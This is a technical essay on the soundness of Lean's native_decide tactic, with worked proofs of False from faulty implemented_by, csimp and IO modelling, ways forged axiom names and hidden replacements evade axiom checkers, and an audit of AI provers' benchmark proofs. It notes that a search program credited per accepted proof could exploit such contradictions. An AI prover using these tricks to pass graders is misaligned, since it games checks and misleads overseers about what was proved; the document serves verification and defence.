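In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, for example, Ramos and Soria (2026) used Lean to analyse Pokémon Trading Card Game tournament results for 14 popular types of deck. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. The most popular deck, Dragapult, made up 15.5 percent of the field but had an expected win rate of only 46.7 percent, and the equilibrium they found did not include it.

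Of the study's 2,627 theorems, 145 use native_decide directly, including all the equilibrium results. Ramos and Soria wrote the calculations with Fin.foldl, a function that processes a fixed range of numbers in order. The calculations aren't especially large, but the kernel doesn't reduce Fin.foldl efficiently, so decide gets stuck or times out. Ramos and Soria think they could rewrite the calculations in a form the kernel can unfold, but they call this a "tractable but costly future engineering task" and expect it to make checking much slower. A provisional proof can easily become permanent this way, because people have little reason to replace it once the theorem is in use.

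Ramos and Soria acknowledge that one bug in the compiler's handling of rational arithmetic over Fin.foldl could invalidate all 145 proofs at once, but add that "no such bugs have been reported in practice". This may well be true of that particular combination, but it gives limited reassurance, because few people are likely to have looked for bugs there, and people have found compiled functions elsewhere in Lean that disagree with their logical definitions, including the string function that Trail of Bits reported. Their statement that the project has no custom axioms is true only of axioms written in the source files, because every native_decide theorem depends on at least one axiom beyond the standard three.

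Even so, a compiler bug is probably not the main risk in a study like this. Lean caught 14 errors during development, and 11 of them were incorrectly copied win rates. When a wrong entry broke the equilibrium conditions, native_decide returned false and the build failed. Ramos and Soria also used a Python script, not Lean, to establish that the symmetric version of the game has only one symmetric equilibrium. Someone who accepts the tournament data and the script has little reason to reject the compiled Lean proofs. That makes native_decide a sensible choice for applied work, but the argument doesn't apply to a library of pure mathematics, where there is no noisy data to pose a larger risk than a compiler bug.

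### Making compiled evaluation trustworthy

Other provers already let users prove theorems with compiled code. Rocq's kernel library includes a module that compares two terms by compiling them to OCaml, and the command native_compute also uses compiled evaluation. As Szeider notes, the resulting theorem has no extra axiom, so the reader gets less warning than in Lean. Rocq does treat its primitive floating-point operations as axioms, according to its manual, and Print Assumptions lists them. Isabelle's eval method runs generated ML code as an oracle, which means Isabelle accepts the code's answers without a derivation and tags them. An older edition of Isabelle's code generation manual warned that this involves "a layered stack of code to be trusted", including the user's own configuration of the code generator. These precedents show that a respected prover can offer compiled evaluation,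 but they don't show that it is safe. People have found critical bugs in Rocq's fast evaluators.

Mirek Olšák argued in December 2025 that native_decide "should eventually become trusted", because in the long run the kernel can't compete with fast evaluation. In the discussion that GasStationManager started, he listed three obstacles and suggested a remedy for each:

- The compiler is large and can have bugs. Lean's developers could prove it correct, which he considered a long-term but realistic project.
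- Users can add their own untrusted implementations. Lean could track which ones a computation used, or offer a safe version of native_decide that runs only trusted code.
- Compiled evaluation can lead to strange but consistent results, such as "non-standard" natural numbers. Users could think of such a number as 10¹⁰⁰, or as any number too large for a real computation to reach.

Böving rejected the plan to verify the compiler because the developers would have to repair the proofs whenever they changed the compiler. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa suggested using a verified compiler once to produce an ordinary proof term, which later compiler changes couldn't affect. Weiyi Wang expected that term to be huge, and Olšák agreed that a large term would lose the speed people wanted from native_decide. Olšák also said he knew of no specification that translated the tactic's behaviour into axioms. Without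 one, it is unclear what a correctness proof would have to show.

Restricting the code looks more practical. Tomas Skrivan proposed a version of native_decide that forbids partial functions, which Lean accepts without a proof that they terminate, and allows implemented_by only for selected functions on numbers, arrays and similar types. This would give general users something like the fixed body of code that bv_decide relies on. Wang raised a harder problem. The compiler had once conflicted with an interpretation of Lean's logic in which types of the same size are equal. The developers fixed that case, but he asked how people would remember to look for others like it. Olšák was willing to give up that interpretation, and wanted people to review the trusted part of the compiler for faulty implementations.

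Böving thought it more realistic to build alternative engines for native computation that people could trust. An engine separate from Lean's compiler could also answer much of the de Bruijn objection, because doubters could use it to repeat a calculation. Nobody in the discussion offered to build such an engine, which would need to be small enough to review and to work from the definitions that the kernel sees.

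## Whether compiled evaluation can prove false statements

Compiled evaluation can prove false statements, and Lean users have published several working proofs of False that rely on it. Until somebody builds a trusted engine of the kind Böving proposed, native_decide depends on Lean's ordinary compiler and every replacement function a computation runs being correct. People disagree about how often these go wrong and whether an honest user is likely to be affected.

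### When the logic and the program disagree

According to the Lean Language Reference, native evaluation can produce an invalid proof whenever its result for a term differs from the kernel's. Suppose the logic gives a closed term t (an expression with no free variables) the value a, but the compiled program returns a different value b.

1. The kernel reduces t to a, which proves t = a.
2. native_decide runs a program that tests whether t equals b. The program returns true, so Lean accepts t = b.
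3. The two equations together give a = b.
4. But a and b are different values, so the kernel can also prove a ≠ b. This is a contradiction, and every proposition follows from it.

Any ordinary proof that t = a is enough for the first step, so the kernel doesn't have to calculate anything. An ordinary proof that two terms are equal also works if the program returns different values for them.

Some disagreements between the logic and compiled code are harmless because reaching them requires already having a contradiction. Lean's exact division of integers takes a proof that there is no remainder, and the compiled version relies on that proof. In *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (Rute, 2025), Robin Arnez had to turn off the kernel's checking to supply a false proof that 2 divides −1. The logic then gave −1 as the quotient and the compiled code gave 0, but Arnez conceded that the example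 didn't really count.

### A definition that is 0 in the logic and 6 when it runs

The simplest real contradiction uses two definitions from Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*. With the proofs added, it looks like this:

```
def six : Nat := 6

@[implemented_by six]
def zero : Nat := 0

theorem zero_eq_zero : zero = 0 := rfl

theorem zero_eq_six : zero = 6 := by native_decide

theorem falsum : False :=
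  absurd (zero_eq_zero.symm.trans zero_eq_six) (by decide)
```

The annotation on the third line makes the compiler use six wherever a program calls zero. It doesn't affect the kernel, which uses the definition below the annotation.

To check zero_eq_zero, the kernel replaces zero with its definition and compares 0 with 0. This is an ordinary proof without any axioms.

For zero_eq_six, Lean compiles the procedure that decides whether two natural numbers are equal and applies it to zero and 6. Because of the annotation, the program compares 6 with 6 and returns true. In Lean 4.29 and later, the tactic then adds an axiom that decide (zero = 6) equals true. The kernel accepts this axiom, although it could have reduced decide (zero = 6) to false. In earlier versions, the kernel got the same wrong answer from the evaluator.

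The last theorem reverses the first equation to get 0 = zero and joins it to zero = 6, which gives 0 = 6. The tactic decide proves that 0 is not 6, and absurd combines the two into a proof of False.

Every step the kernel checked is valid. The annotation introduced the false assumption that zero and six are interchangeable. Carneiro therefore wrote that when someone uses compiled evaluation, every implemented_by annotation is "effectively an axiom". He blamed a similar contradiction on his own choice of an unsound replacement.

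Carneiro originally used the pair to show a danger that doesn't involve native_decide. The kernel can prove that zero is less than 3, so Lean lets a program read position zero of a three-element array. The compiled program instead reads position 6, past the end of the array. A mismatch between the logic and the code can therefore corrupt an ordinary program's memory, so Lean's developers have good reason to fix these errors even for people who never use compiled evaluation in a proof.

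### Replacements and assumptions that an author adds

The example above required an implemented_by annotation. Arnez puts extern "in the same realm", but extern's replacement code is in another language, so Lean has no second definition that a user could reason about. To cause a new contradiction this way, an author has to add the annotation and link it to a routine that behaves differently from the definition.

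A csimp replacement is safer because it comes with a theorem that the old function equals the new one. If that theorem depends only on the standard axioms, then in Lean's logic, swapping the functions can't change the answer. However, an author could prove the theorem from a false axiom or leave a gap in its proof. The compiled program would then use the replacement, but Lean would not list the false axiom by name among the axioms of a theorem proved by running that program. In the discussion that Voss started, Carneiro suggested that Lean track the axioms behind csimp proofs to address this case. As before, the author has to add an annotation for the replacement to happen.

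Compiled evaluation can also lead to a contradiction when combined with an axiom that is harmless without it. *Cardinality model incompatible with Lean compiler* (Hernández, 2025) starts from the axiom that two types are equal whenever their elements can be paired off one to one. Some models of Lean's logic satisfy this axiom. Hernández then builds a version of the natural numbers in which 0 and 1 are the same element. Its elements can still be paired off with the ordinary natural numbers, so the axiom makes the two types equal, and Lean can cast an element of one to the other.

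In the logic, casting 0 and casting 1 must give the same result, because they are the same element. When the program runs, a cast leaves the stored data unchanged, so the results are still 0 and 1, and native_decide proves that the results differ. Lean without the extra axiom is unaffected, but someone who studies the consequences of such an axiom can't safely use compiled evaluation alongside it. Weiyi Wang raised this conflict as an objection to trusting the compiler. According to Olšák, the example the developers fixed used an unsafe implemented_by replacement, but Hernández's own example contains no such annotation.

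### Errors in Lean's own code

Lean's core library replaces many definitions with separate implementations for compiled code, and every user runs them. If one of these implementations is wrong, native_decide could prove a false statement without the proof's author annotating anything.

cmlsharp (2025), in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, found such an error in December 2025. The function Array.foldl goes through an array and combines its elements, for example by adding them up. An optional argument, stop, sets the position at which to finish. cmlsharp added up the array 1, 2, 3 with stop set to 5, beyond the end. The logical definition treats a stop that is too large as the end of the array, so the sum is 6. Lean's library had an implemented_by annotation that replaced an underlying function with a faster one, and the faster one returned the starting value, 0. The kernel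 proved that the sum was 6, native_decide proved that it was 0, and the contradiction took five lines.

A compiler can also generate the wrong code when every replacement is correct. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, reported a case in a release candidate of Lean 4.25. The type UInt64 holds whole numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and wraps around at the ends, so converting 2⁶⁴ gives 0, and subtracting 1 from that gives 2⁶⁴ − 1. The kernel computed this number, but the compiled program returned 1. Irving imported only one file, from Batteries, a community library that extends Lean's own. Böving posted a fix less than five hours later.

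The most recent of these cases, which Trail of Bits reported in September 2026, involves String.Pos.Raw.extract, a function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Using the string "a truly marvelous proof", Trail of Bits proved that the empty string equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction. The editor showed the blue check marks that normally indicate a finished proof. The error affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Trail of Bits found it while testing a code-review method with the AI model GPT-5.6.

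The runtime that supports every compiled Lean program can also have faults. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes an experiment on lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean. Across 105 million runs on automatically generated inputs, the experiment found no memory vulnerabilities in the verified Lean code, but it found that a runtime function for allocating arrays could write past the end of its memory in every version of Lean up to that time. Nobody turned this bug into a proof of False, but native_decide relies on the same runtime.

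Compiled code and Lean's logic can also disagree in more places as the logic covers more of what programs do. Until version 4.33, floating-point numbers were opaque, meaning the logic did not describe how they behave. Lean could prove very little about them, so a compiled result had little to contradict. The Lean Language Reference describes a new logical model of floating-point numbers, which the developers compared with the native code on a set of test cases. The model lets people prove more, but a native operation that differs from it on an untested input could now produce a contradiction.

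### The input-output contradiction of 2025

A function in Lean's logic always returns the same result for the same input, but a program that reads a clock or a file can return different results each time it runs. Lean models such a program as a function that takes the current state of the outside world as an extra input and returns a new state along with its result.

In early 2025, Lean defined the type of these states, `IO.RealWorld`, as a type with only one value. The developers wrote in a source code comment that they meant to hide this definition, but they had not yet done so. Anyone could therefore pass that value to an action, take out its result and discard the new state. This produced an ordinary function in Lean's logic, although its result depended on the machine.

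In May, Rute asked for ways to prove False with native_decide that needed no new axiom and no new implemented_by annotation. Bhavik Mehta pointed to Lean issue 7463, which he described as "somewhat a mix" of two methods that Rute already knew. The next day Arnez posted a contradiction that met the request. It used heartbeats, Lean's running count of how much work it has done:

1. Define a function that takes a number x, adds x to the heartbeat count and returns the new count.
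2. Call it once with x and once with x + 1 − 1. These inputs are equal, so the tactic simp can prove that the results are equal.
3. Run both calls as compiled code. The count has gone up between them, so native_decide proves that the results are different.

Arnez explained that the logic allowed only one state of the real world, and he was "pretty sure" there were more. Carneiro had posted a similar contradiction in October 2023 that read random bytes. It worked only a quarter of the time and at first showed no axioms at all. Rute found the heartbeat version the most interesting so far because he could fit it inside a single tactic proof, using only the usual tactics. Someone who can write only the proof of a given theorem could therefore use it, but couldn't use a contradiction that needs an annotated definition elsewhere in the file.

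On 30 July, Rute tried the contradiction on a development version of Lean and thought the developers had patched it. Eight minutes later Arnez replied that they had not, and that "the compiler just got better at inlining". Inlining means replacing a call to a function with the function's body, and here it stopped the example from producing two different counts. Rute added an unused parameter to the function and gave it a different value in each call, and the contradiction worked again. Within the hour he had a simpler version that ignored its input. Tests for this kind of error can therefore mislead, because an example can stop working while the mismatch behind it remains.

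The actual fix was Cameron Zwarich's change 9631, which made IO.RealWorld opaque, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.24.0 (2025-10-14)* (2025). The logic no longer reveals what the type contains, so a user can't write a specific value where an action expects a state of the world. The user can't leave the state unspecified either, because native_decide rejects terms with free variables, as Eric Wieser had checked in May. The heartbeat contradiction therefore fails in Lean 4.24 and later. Zwarich said the change also dealt with Carneiro's first random-byte example, whose list of axioms would now always include sorryAx, the sign of an incomplete proof.

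This did not make Lean's model of input and output accurate. Carneiro had warned in May that hiding the type would not be enough, because an action would still be a function from one state of the world to the next, and a program could keep an old state and reuse it. In the logic, this returns the world to an earlier time, but the implementation ignores the state it receives and carries on. Voss (2024), in *Semantics of IO don't match provable properties?*, had already written a program like this. It prints "hello", discards the resulting state, and prints "ok" from the original one. In the logic, the first message is never printed, but the running program prints both.

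It is less clear that this mismatch leads to a contradiction. Voss could see how it might produce a false result inside an input-output program, but not how to turn that result into a proof of False. Carneiro explained the mismatch without giving such a proof. On 31 July, Parth Shastri warned that ST, a related type for programs that change stored values, was "also problematic". By December the developers had rebuilt ST and the basic input-output type on another opaque type, called Void. Böving explained in *What does Void do?* (West, 2025) that Void saves memory because an action no longer has to return a state along with its result. He did not present it as a fix for the mismatch.

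### How likely a false theorem is

Rute and Carneiro drew different lessons from this. Zwarich said he wanted a plan to fix every known bug in native_decide, starting with those that AI systems might run into during training. Rute replied that the most likely real cases were wrong implemented_by annotations, "but they are already fixed immediately when found". Voss had asked Carneiro how confident he was that the implemented_by and extern annotations in Lean's core library were consistent with the logic. Carneiro answered, "it's definitely not", and gave input-output functions as the reason.

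These claims are compatible because one is about how common the errors are and how long they last, and the other is about whether any exist. Later findings support Carneiro on whether any exist, even though change 9631 removed his main example. Within a year of that change reaching users, people had found the errors in UInt64, Array.foldl and the string function, none of which involves input or output. In May 2025, Carneiro had said that, apart from those already mentioned, there were no known obvious counterexamples to the idea that pure functions compile correctly. That is no longer true, and it would be unwise to assume that the error in the string function was the last.

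Rute was right about Array.foldl, which had a wrong implemented_by annotation, but the UInt64 error came from code generation. His remark about speed is also fairly accurate. In the string case, a developer proposed a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the team merged it about three hours after the report. Resolving the remaining disagreement between the code and the logic took five days. But an error that is fixed quickly once reported may have gone unnoticed for a long time, and the fix doesn't help a project that stays on an older version of Lean.

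The kernel has had contradictions too. In the discussion that Rute started, Mehta posted one that used `decide +kernel` to prove that 0 squared is not 0, and said that another change fixed it. Carneiro judged in 2023 that inconsistencies in compiled evaluation are "considerably more frequent" than soundness bugs in the kernel, and the cases since then give no reason to doubt it. Those in compiled evaluation are also easier to exploit. The kernel bug of July 2026 required a malicious program that manipulated Lean itself, while the `Array.foldl` contradiction needed only a sum with the wrong stopping point.

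Although these errors make it possible to prove a contradiction, they are unlikely to lead an honest user to a false theorem. If the user states a true theorem and hits one of the errors, native_decide will usually fail because the program returns the wrong answer. A false theorem gets through only if the user states something false and the error makes that statement evaluate to true. None of the known errors affects a calculation like the squares below 10,000. GasStationManager, who tested the tool for replacing native_decide on proofs by two AI provers, considers most uses of the tactic in AI-written proofs benign.

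None of this protects against someone looking for a contradiction. They can choose the array, the stopping point and the statement, and once they have proved False they can prove any theorem. A search program that gets credit for every accepted proof can do the same, whether or not anyone intended it to cheat. In both cases, the errors that matter most are those that need only ordinary imports, because a rule against new annotations and axioms in the source file would not prevent their use.

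## Whether a check can separate safe uses from unsafe ones

A project might want to accept a calculation involving the squares below 10,000 but reject a contradiction built on a faulty array function. Both can go through native_decide, so a check that separates them would have to determine which code ran and whether it was correct. Lean's tools do an easier check, which is to look for signs of compiled evaluation in a theorem's list of axioms. In 2023, some proofs that used compiled evaluation were found to show no sign of it in that list.

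### The contradiction that showed no axioms

On 10 October 2023, Carneiro posted a proof of False that, according to #print axioms, did not depend on any axioms. It used Lean.reduceBool, the function that made the kernel call the evaluator:

1. Define a Boolean, foo, that reads a random byte and is true if the byte is at least 128.
2. Have the kernel check that Lean.reduceBool foo equals false. The kernel runs the program, and the check succeeds if the byte is low.
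3. Have the kernel check that Lean.reduceBool foo equals true. The program runs again, and this time the check succeeds if the byte is high.
4. Join the two equations to get false = true.

Each check succeeds half the time, so the whole proof worked only one time in four. Carneiro suggested a more reliable version that creates a file if it doesn't exist and deletes it if it does, so the answer alternates.

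Lean already had the axiom Lean.ofReduceBool to mark compiled evaluation. But a proof needs that axiom only to turn a result about Lean.reduceBool foo into one about foo, and both of Carneiro's equations were about Lean.reduceBool foo. Their proofs relied only on the kernel's special rule, which #print axioms did not track.

Carneiro proposed turning Lean.reduceBool into an axiom. The developers couldn't do that because the function has to be computable. Instead, their change 2654, released in Lean 4.2.0-rc2, added a marker axiom, Lean.trustCompiler, and made the definition of Lean.reduceBool refer to it. Any theorem that used the function then also depended on the axiom.

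The first draft of the marker was an axiom stating False. Tomas Skrivan found it odd to declare that trusting the compiler lets you prove False, and pointed out that an axiom stating True would work just as well. He was right, because #print axioms reports an axiom's name regardless of its statement. The draft was also dangerous, because someone could have cited the axiom directly to prove a false theorem, which would have carried the same label as a legitimate computation. The developers changed the statement to True within hours.

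Even then, the list of axioms for a native_decide theorem might omit the marker, Lean.trustCompiler, according to The Lean Language Reference. Examples that users posted in March and May 2025 show Lean.ofReduceBool alone. Lean's code for collecting axioms did not follow references from one axiom to another until change 8842 fixed this.

### Searching the source text

A simpler check would search the source file for the word `native_decide`, but it would miss other spellings of the tactic, such as `decide +native`. It would also miss proofs that trust compiled code without using the tactic. Before Lean 4.29, an author could apply `Lean.ofReduceBool` directly, and since then any custom tactic can call `Lean.Meta.nativeEqTrue`, the function that runs the program and adds the axiom.

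Adding these names to the search doesn't solve the problem, because Lean lets users define new syntax that gives the tactic another name or changes what an existing tactic does. The computation may also be in an imported file that the search doesn't cover. Text search is good enough for reminding honest contributors of a rule, which is how Mathlib's linter uses it.

Searching the source for annotations that replace compiled code is more useful, because they are hard to find later. SafeVerify compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement by reading .olean files, where Lean stores processed definitions and proofs. Its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, says implemented_by and extern are difficult to catch in these files and suggests banning them in the source if they matter.

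Annotations that replace a definition's compiled code can't affect a proof if the checker rejects every compiled result. They can still affect a program that somebody intends to run, so a contest that asks for verified code has a reason to ban them even if it also bans native_decide.

A source search can miss replacements too. In the 2023 discussion, Mac Malone described a metaprogram (a program that operates on Lean itself) that directly overwrites a definition's compiled form. This has the same effect as `implemented_by`, but without the annotation. He thought finding such changes would require an external tool that recompiles the code under restrictions.

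### What compiled code does not record

Lean users have also proposed examining the computation itself. In *Type theory of lean 4*, a discussion begun by Cheval (2022), Carneiro suggested listing every implemented_by function that a compiled proof could reach, which would give a reviewer a finite set of replacements to read. He argued that without the replacements, the compiler is at least bounded, so people can audit it once, whatever they compile with it.

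Leonardo de Moura agreed that such a list would help but did not think it would be enough. The reader would still be trusting a new and complex compiler, and an audit would also have to cover low-level C code in the runtime. "Who is going to do the audit?" he asked. He called dependency tracking a low priority but said that Lean would add it, including for csimp.

Three years later, csimp still had the gap Carneiro had described in that discussion. Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, defined a number as 1, proved it equal to 2 from an axiom that stated False, and used csimp to make the compiler replace it with 2. Then native_decide proved that the number was 2, and #print axioms listed only Lean.ofReduceBool, not the false axiom.

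Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, suggested forbidding nonstandard axioms in csimp theorems. Wieser preferred a warning that a replacement relying on such axioms is no safer than implemented_by. Morrison wanted the warning to ignore sorry, the placeholder for a missing proof, but Wieser objected that people could then think a theorem was complete when its author had only hidden the gap behind a csimp.

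A month earlier, Meiburg had proposed an option that would make native_decide reject implemented_by. He thought that mathematicians objected mainly to this annotation and that csimp met most of their need for speed. His option would not have stopped Wieser's example, which contains no implemented_by. A stricter option would have to reject every kind of unproved replacement and check the axioms used to prove the rest. It would also need exceptions for Lean's core library, because some critical features depend on these annotations, as Carneiro said in 2023.

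All of this assumes that Lean can still identify the replacements it used. In May 2025, Carneiro gave an example where it could not. He set up a false replacement that applied only within one part of a file, compiled a program there and used its answer to prove False. After that part of the file, the replacement no longer applied, and the definitions looked ordinary. Lean reported no csimp annotation on them, and their own axiom lists were empty. The compiled program returned true but contained no record that a replacement had produced that answer.

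Carneiro also made a later call to bv_decide return this proof, so the false theorem appeared to come from a reputable tactic. Henrik Böving had wondered whether #print axioms could display the term that the program evaluated, which he thought would resist cheating. Carneiro replied that he had designed the example to defeat every way of inspecting it afterwards, including that one.

A person could also catch the error in his example by inspection, because the program's definition reduces to false in one or two steps, although it has supposedly been proved true. The kernel could make the same comparison for any small calculation, but proofs that rely on such calculations don't need compiled code. The kernel can't do the larger calculations that do need it, such as checking a certificate several gigabytes long.

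Böving defends bv_decide on the grounds that it runs only reviewable code from Lean's core library. This defence avoids this difficulty because it doesn't rely on inspecting a finished proof. But it helps only people who know that the real bv_decide ran, and someone who receives a proof from a stranger doesn't know that. Böving also described the replacements in the core library as some of the best-tested code Lean has. Seven months after he wrote this, a user found the fault in one of them that led to the Array.foldl contradiction.

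### What the axioms reveal since Lean 4.29

Carneiro wrote in 2025 that the problem was always a need for "better tracking for ofReduceBool". In February 2026, Breitner announced a change (RFC 12216, implemented in pull request 12217) that provides some of this tracking by giving each computation its own named axiom. Readers can now count the computations behind a theorem and see the exact expression each program evaluated.

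Newcomers can't tell from the axioms' names alone what they are trusting. Morrison suggested attaching a note to each axiom to explain that users need not trust the SAT solver but do trust bv_decide's verification code. Wieser worried about thousands of copies of the same note and proposed wrapping the axioms in a single documented type. Breitner thought both ideas were worth considering.

The axiom does not list the replacements that were in effect when the program ran. If someone repeated Carneiro's trick in Lean 4.29, the tactic would add an axiom that a Boolean defined as false equals true, and the kernel would accept it. An attacker could also write a false axiom by hand and give it a name of the form that bv_decide generates. A filter that accepts every name containing "bv_decide" would let it through. Checking that the axiom equates a Boolean expression with true would stop only the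 crudest forgeries, because the expression might still be false.

### Searching for forbidden axioms or allowing only known ones

Some automated graders read the axiom list and reject a proof if they find a forbidden name. Others use an axiom allow-list, which rejects a proof unless every axiom it depends on is on a fixed list. In an ordinary proof the two methods usually agree. For compiled evaluation, the names that a search has to look for have changed several times:

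| Lean version | Theorem proved by native_decide | Theorem that uses only Lean.reduceBool |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.2.0-rc2 | Lean.ofReduceBool | No axiom |
| From 4.2.0-rc2 until change 8842 | Lean.ofReduceBool, sometimes without Lean.trustCompiler | Lean.trustCompiler |
| From change 8842 to 4.28 | Lean.ofReduceBool and Lean.trustCompiler | Lean.trustCompiler |
| 4.29 and later | One axiom per computation | Lean.trustCompiler, while the old functions remain |

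Before Lean 4.29, a filter that looked only for Lean.ofReduceBool had a gap. Robin Arnez showed, in the discussion that Hanson started, that a proof could obtain the same power with only Lean.trustCompiler on its list of axioms. Until change 8842, a filter that looked only for Lean.trustCompiler could miss ordinary native_decide proofs. A third axiom, Lean.ofReduceNat, does for natural numbers what Lean.ofReduceBool does for Booleans. In the discussion *where is `Lean.ofReduceNat` used?* (Inoue, 2025), Carneiro wanted to remove it because a proof can always use Lean.ofReduceBool instead, by running the program first and then asserting its result, and another user remarked that bugs go unnoticed in unused features.

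Since Lean 4.29, even a filter that looks for all three old names misses ordinary native_decide proofs. This isn't in the release notes, and it is easy to overlook because the filter still runs after an upgrade but no longer finds anything.

An allow-list that contains only the three standard axioms should still reject these proofs, along with any that rely on axioms Lean's developers add later. According to its Reservoir page, SafeVerify accepts only those three.

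LeanParanoia, another checking tool, uses both methods. Its sample output on Reservoir reports a native_decide theorem twice, once for two disallowed axioms, Lean.ofReduceBool and Lean.trustCompiler, and once under a separate heading for native computation. These are the axiom names used before Lean 4.29. With a newer version, the tool should still report disallowed axioms, but under different names. Whether the second report still appears depends on how the tool recognises native computation.

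Lean's developers do not seem to have removed the old functions yet. The June 2026 edition of the Lean Language Reference still describes their removal as a future step, and the reference's release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (August 2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (September 2026) do not list it among the breaking changes. As long as the old functions remain, a search for forbidden names has to cover the old axioms as well as the new ones. An allow-list needs no change unless it permits Lean.trustCompiler and its owner uses it with Lean's own kernel.

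### What four checking tools do with such a proof

An allow-list is only as reliable as the program that reads the axioms. The `#print axioms` command runs in the same Lean session as the proof, which a malicious file can interfere with. The Lean Language Reference therefore recommends further tools for proofs from untrusted sources, and the change in Lean 4.29 affects each of these tools differently.

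lean4checker takes the definitions and proofs that Lean has stored and runs them through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a tactic added without having the kernel check them. The tool also rejected the random-byte contradiction of 2023, which surprised Carneiro, because he expected it to accept the example whenever the bytes came out right. Timo Carlin-Burns found the reason. lean4checker did not give the kernel a compiled version of foo, so the kernel reported an unknown declaration. It gave the same error for a harmless program that always returned true.

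People disagreed about whether lean4checker should reject native_decide proofs. One developer said they wanted it to. Carneiro thought it should accept such a proof and report the axiom, unless the kernel should not have Lean.reduceBool at all. The limitation helped anyone who wanted to keep compiled evaluation out, because native_decide proofs failed the check whether or not their answers were right.

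That protection is probably gone, because since 4.29 the kernel can check a stored native_decide proof without a compiler. Carneiro warned in October 2023 that lean4checker did not report which axioms a proof used, so a proof with a bad axiom could pass. If the tool still works this way, it should now accept native_decide proofs without flagging them. A project that relied on lean4checker to exclude them needs a separate axiom check.

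Nanoda both rechecks a proof and compares its axioms with a list of permitted ones. A setting in its configuration file, which *nanoda lib* describes, determines whether any other axiom causes a hard error.

The comparator tool is designed to check proofs that may be malicious. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox to protect the rest of the computer. It exports the result, then rechecks the proof outside the sandbox and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. The sample configuration on Reservoir allows only the three standard axioms and leaves the additional check by Nanoda off.

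The following table gives the expected treatment of a native_decide proof. The entries for lean4checker, Nanoda and comparator since 4.29 are inferred from how the tools work.

| Tool | Up to Lean 4.28 | Lean 4.29 and later |
|---|---|---|
| #print axioms | Lists Lean.ofReduceBool, usually with Lean.trustCompiler | Lists one axiom per computation |
| lean4checker | Fails, because it can't run the program | Accepts the proof and doesn't mention the axiom |
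| Nanoda | Fails, because it can't run the program | Rejects the proof unless its user permits the new axiom |
| comparator | Fails, because it can't run the program | Rejects the proof unless its user permits the new axiom |

Turning on Nanoda in comparator is worthwhile even for proofs that don't use compiled evaluation. Lean 4.33 fixed several kernel soundness bugs, and at least two of them affected people who used comparator without an external checker. But Nanoda doesn't catch everything. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, which Lean 4.34 closed, and Nanoda accepted one of the proofs.

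With the standard list, comparator rejects both the squares theorem and the Array.foldl contradiction. A user can allow particular computations by adding the names of their axioms to the list, but Lean generates those names when the tactic runs, so the user can't reliably list them in advance. They would have to build the proof, read each new axiom, decide whether to believe it, and then run comparator again. Comparator could confirm that the theorem follows from the equations the user has accepted, but the user would still need some other reason to believe those equations.

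## How provers have used native_decide and how benchmarks score it

Developers of AI provers often publish the proofs behind a benchmark result, so others can check which axioms each proof depends on. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) checked 635 published proofs and found that eleven used native_decide. All eleven came from the prover Kimina, and rejecting them would lower its reported score by about 4.5 percentage points.

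### The ProofGate audit

ProofGate, part of the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, combines four checks into a single score called Faithful-Pass. It inspects the axioms behind each proof, searches for banned tactics, looks for counterexamples to the statement being proved, and automatically estimates how well the formal statement matches the original problem in ordinary language.

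Yang and colleagues applied the axiom check with two trusted bases, a strict one and a wider one that also allows the axioms through which Lean trusts its compiler. The proofs all came from miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems, many from mathematics competitions, split evenly into validation and test sets.

| Prover | Proofs checked | Pass if the compiler is trusted | Pass under the strict base |
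|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (both halves) | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B (test half) | 197 | 197 | 186 |

None of the 635 proofs contains sorry or an axiom that the prover invented. The eleven that fail under the strict base are the only ones that use native_decide. Yang and colleagues looked at a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, but the files released as its miniF2F proofs contain only the problem statements, with sorry in place of the proofs.

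The audit doesn't show why DeepSeek's proofs never use native_decide. The model may have had little reason to learn the tactic, or the developers may have filtered it out before publishing. The perfect result also needs some caution, because a bug in Lean versions before 4.20 let the `apply?` tactic report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports at least three claimed DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs that relied on this bug, including one on miniF2F. Either that proof isn't among the 438, or the axiom check missed it.

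Kimina's developers used Lean 4.15. Anyone who repeats the audit on Lean 4.29 or later would need to change the wider trusted base, because a list that permits only the old compiler axioms would reject the eleven proofs even when the auditor means to trust the compiler.

### Kimina's score under a strict rule

Kimina's developers have released two models with 72 billion parameters, and the name in the audit could refer to either. They released Kimina-Prover Preview in April 2025, and Bailey (2025), in *Kimina Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread*, introduced its successor in July. The number of proofs points to the Preview. In the discussion that Baksys (2025), in *Kimina Prover Preview*, opened, the developers released an archive of the miniF2F test proofs the model had found. A reader, Qian Hong, plotted the lengths of 196 of them after leaving out one very long proof, which makes 197.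 The reported score also fits, because the Preview solved 80.7 percent of the test problems:

- With compiled evaluation allowed, 197 of 244 problems is 80.7 percent.
- Without the eleven native_decide proofs, 186 of 244 problems is 76.2 percent.

The denominator was in some doubt because a sentence in the Kimina paper seemed to say that the developers had removed the AMC, AIME and IMO competition problems. Jia Li, one of the developers, explained that they had removed these problems from the training data and tested the model on all 244.

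However, 76.2 percent may understate the model's strict score, which counts only proofs that rest on the standard axioms. Kimina's developers let the model make many independent attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if Lean accepts at least one. The archive appears to contain one proof per problem, so the model may also have proved some of the eleven without native_decide in attempts that nobody published. Removing all eleven assumes that it proved none of them that way.

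For the attempts the model made, the strict score therefore lies between 76.2 and 80.7 percent. If the developers kept every accepted attempt, they could find the exact score by checking which axioms each one uses. A new run could give a different result, particularly if the developers told the model to avoid `native_decide` or allowed more attempts.

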